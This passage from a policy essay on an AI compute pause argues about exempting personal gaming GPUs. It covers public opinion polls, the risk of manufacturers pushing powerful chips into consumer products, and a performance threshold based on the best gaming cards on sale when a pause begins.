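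Much of the support for limiting data centres comes from concern about problems that gaming PCs do not cause. Bloomberg Law's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) mentions communities' concerns about energy costs, water and the local environment. Someone who opposes a data centre because it might raise their electricity bill has no similar reason to oppose a neighbour's graphics card. Public support for limits on industrial compute may therefore not extend to personal machines.

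Opinion polls have the same limitation. In a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In another survey that year, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Neither question was about registering a graphics card or accepting a remote switch in one's own PC, and people who want AI companies to slow down could still refuse both.

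### What an exemption would do to the chip market

Exempting personal GPUs would make a pause easier to agree on. Governments would still have to inspect data centres and chip factories, which belong to relatively few companies, but they could promise not to monitor citizens' computers. Countries that distrust one another would have fewer remote hardware controls to argue about. Gamers, artists, small laboratories and people who run AI models at home would have little reason to oppose a pause.

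But an exemption could encourage manufacturers to put their best chips in consumer products. Aarne and Petrie note that the leading gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than the leading data-centre chips, and may be better value. Large companies avoid them for legal and practical reasons. A pause would make gaming cards the only powerful chips people could buy and use freely, so demand would rise for faster cards with more memory and better links. Chip factories would have the spare capacity to make them. The RTX 4090 D shows that a manufacturer will readily design a product to fit just inside a legal limit.

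Gaming cards have not improved fast enough by themselves to cause this problem. Between the RTX 4090 in late 2022 and the RTX 5090 in early 2025, the number of top cards needed to match 16 H100s fell from 48 to 38. At that rate, a single card would take more than 30 years to match them. But a pause could speed up the improvement by making consumer cards far more valuable for AI.

A government could prevent this without regulating any owner. It could define the exemption by a card's speed, memory and network links, with limits set at the level of the best gaming cards on sale when the pause began. Manufacturers could keep selling those cards and making them cheaper, but anything more powerful would count as industrial hardware. The limits would not affect anything people already owned. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of gaming cards about every two years, so gamers would miss roughly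 one upgrade during a two-year pause.
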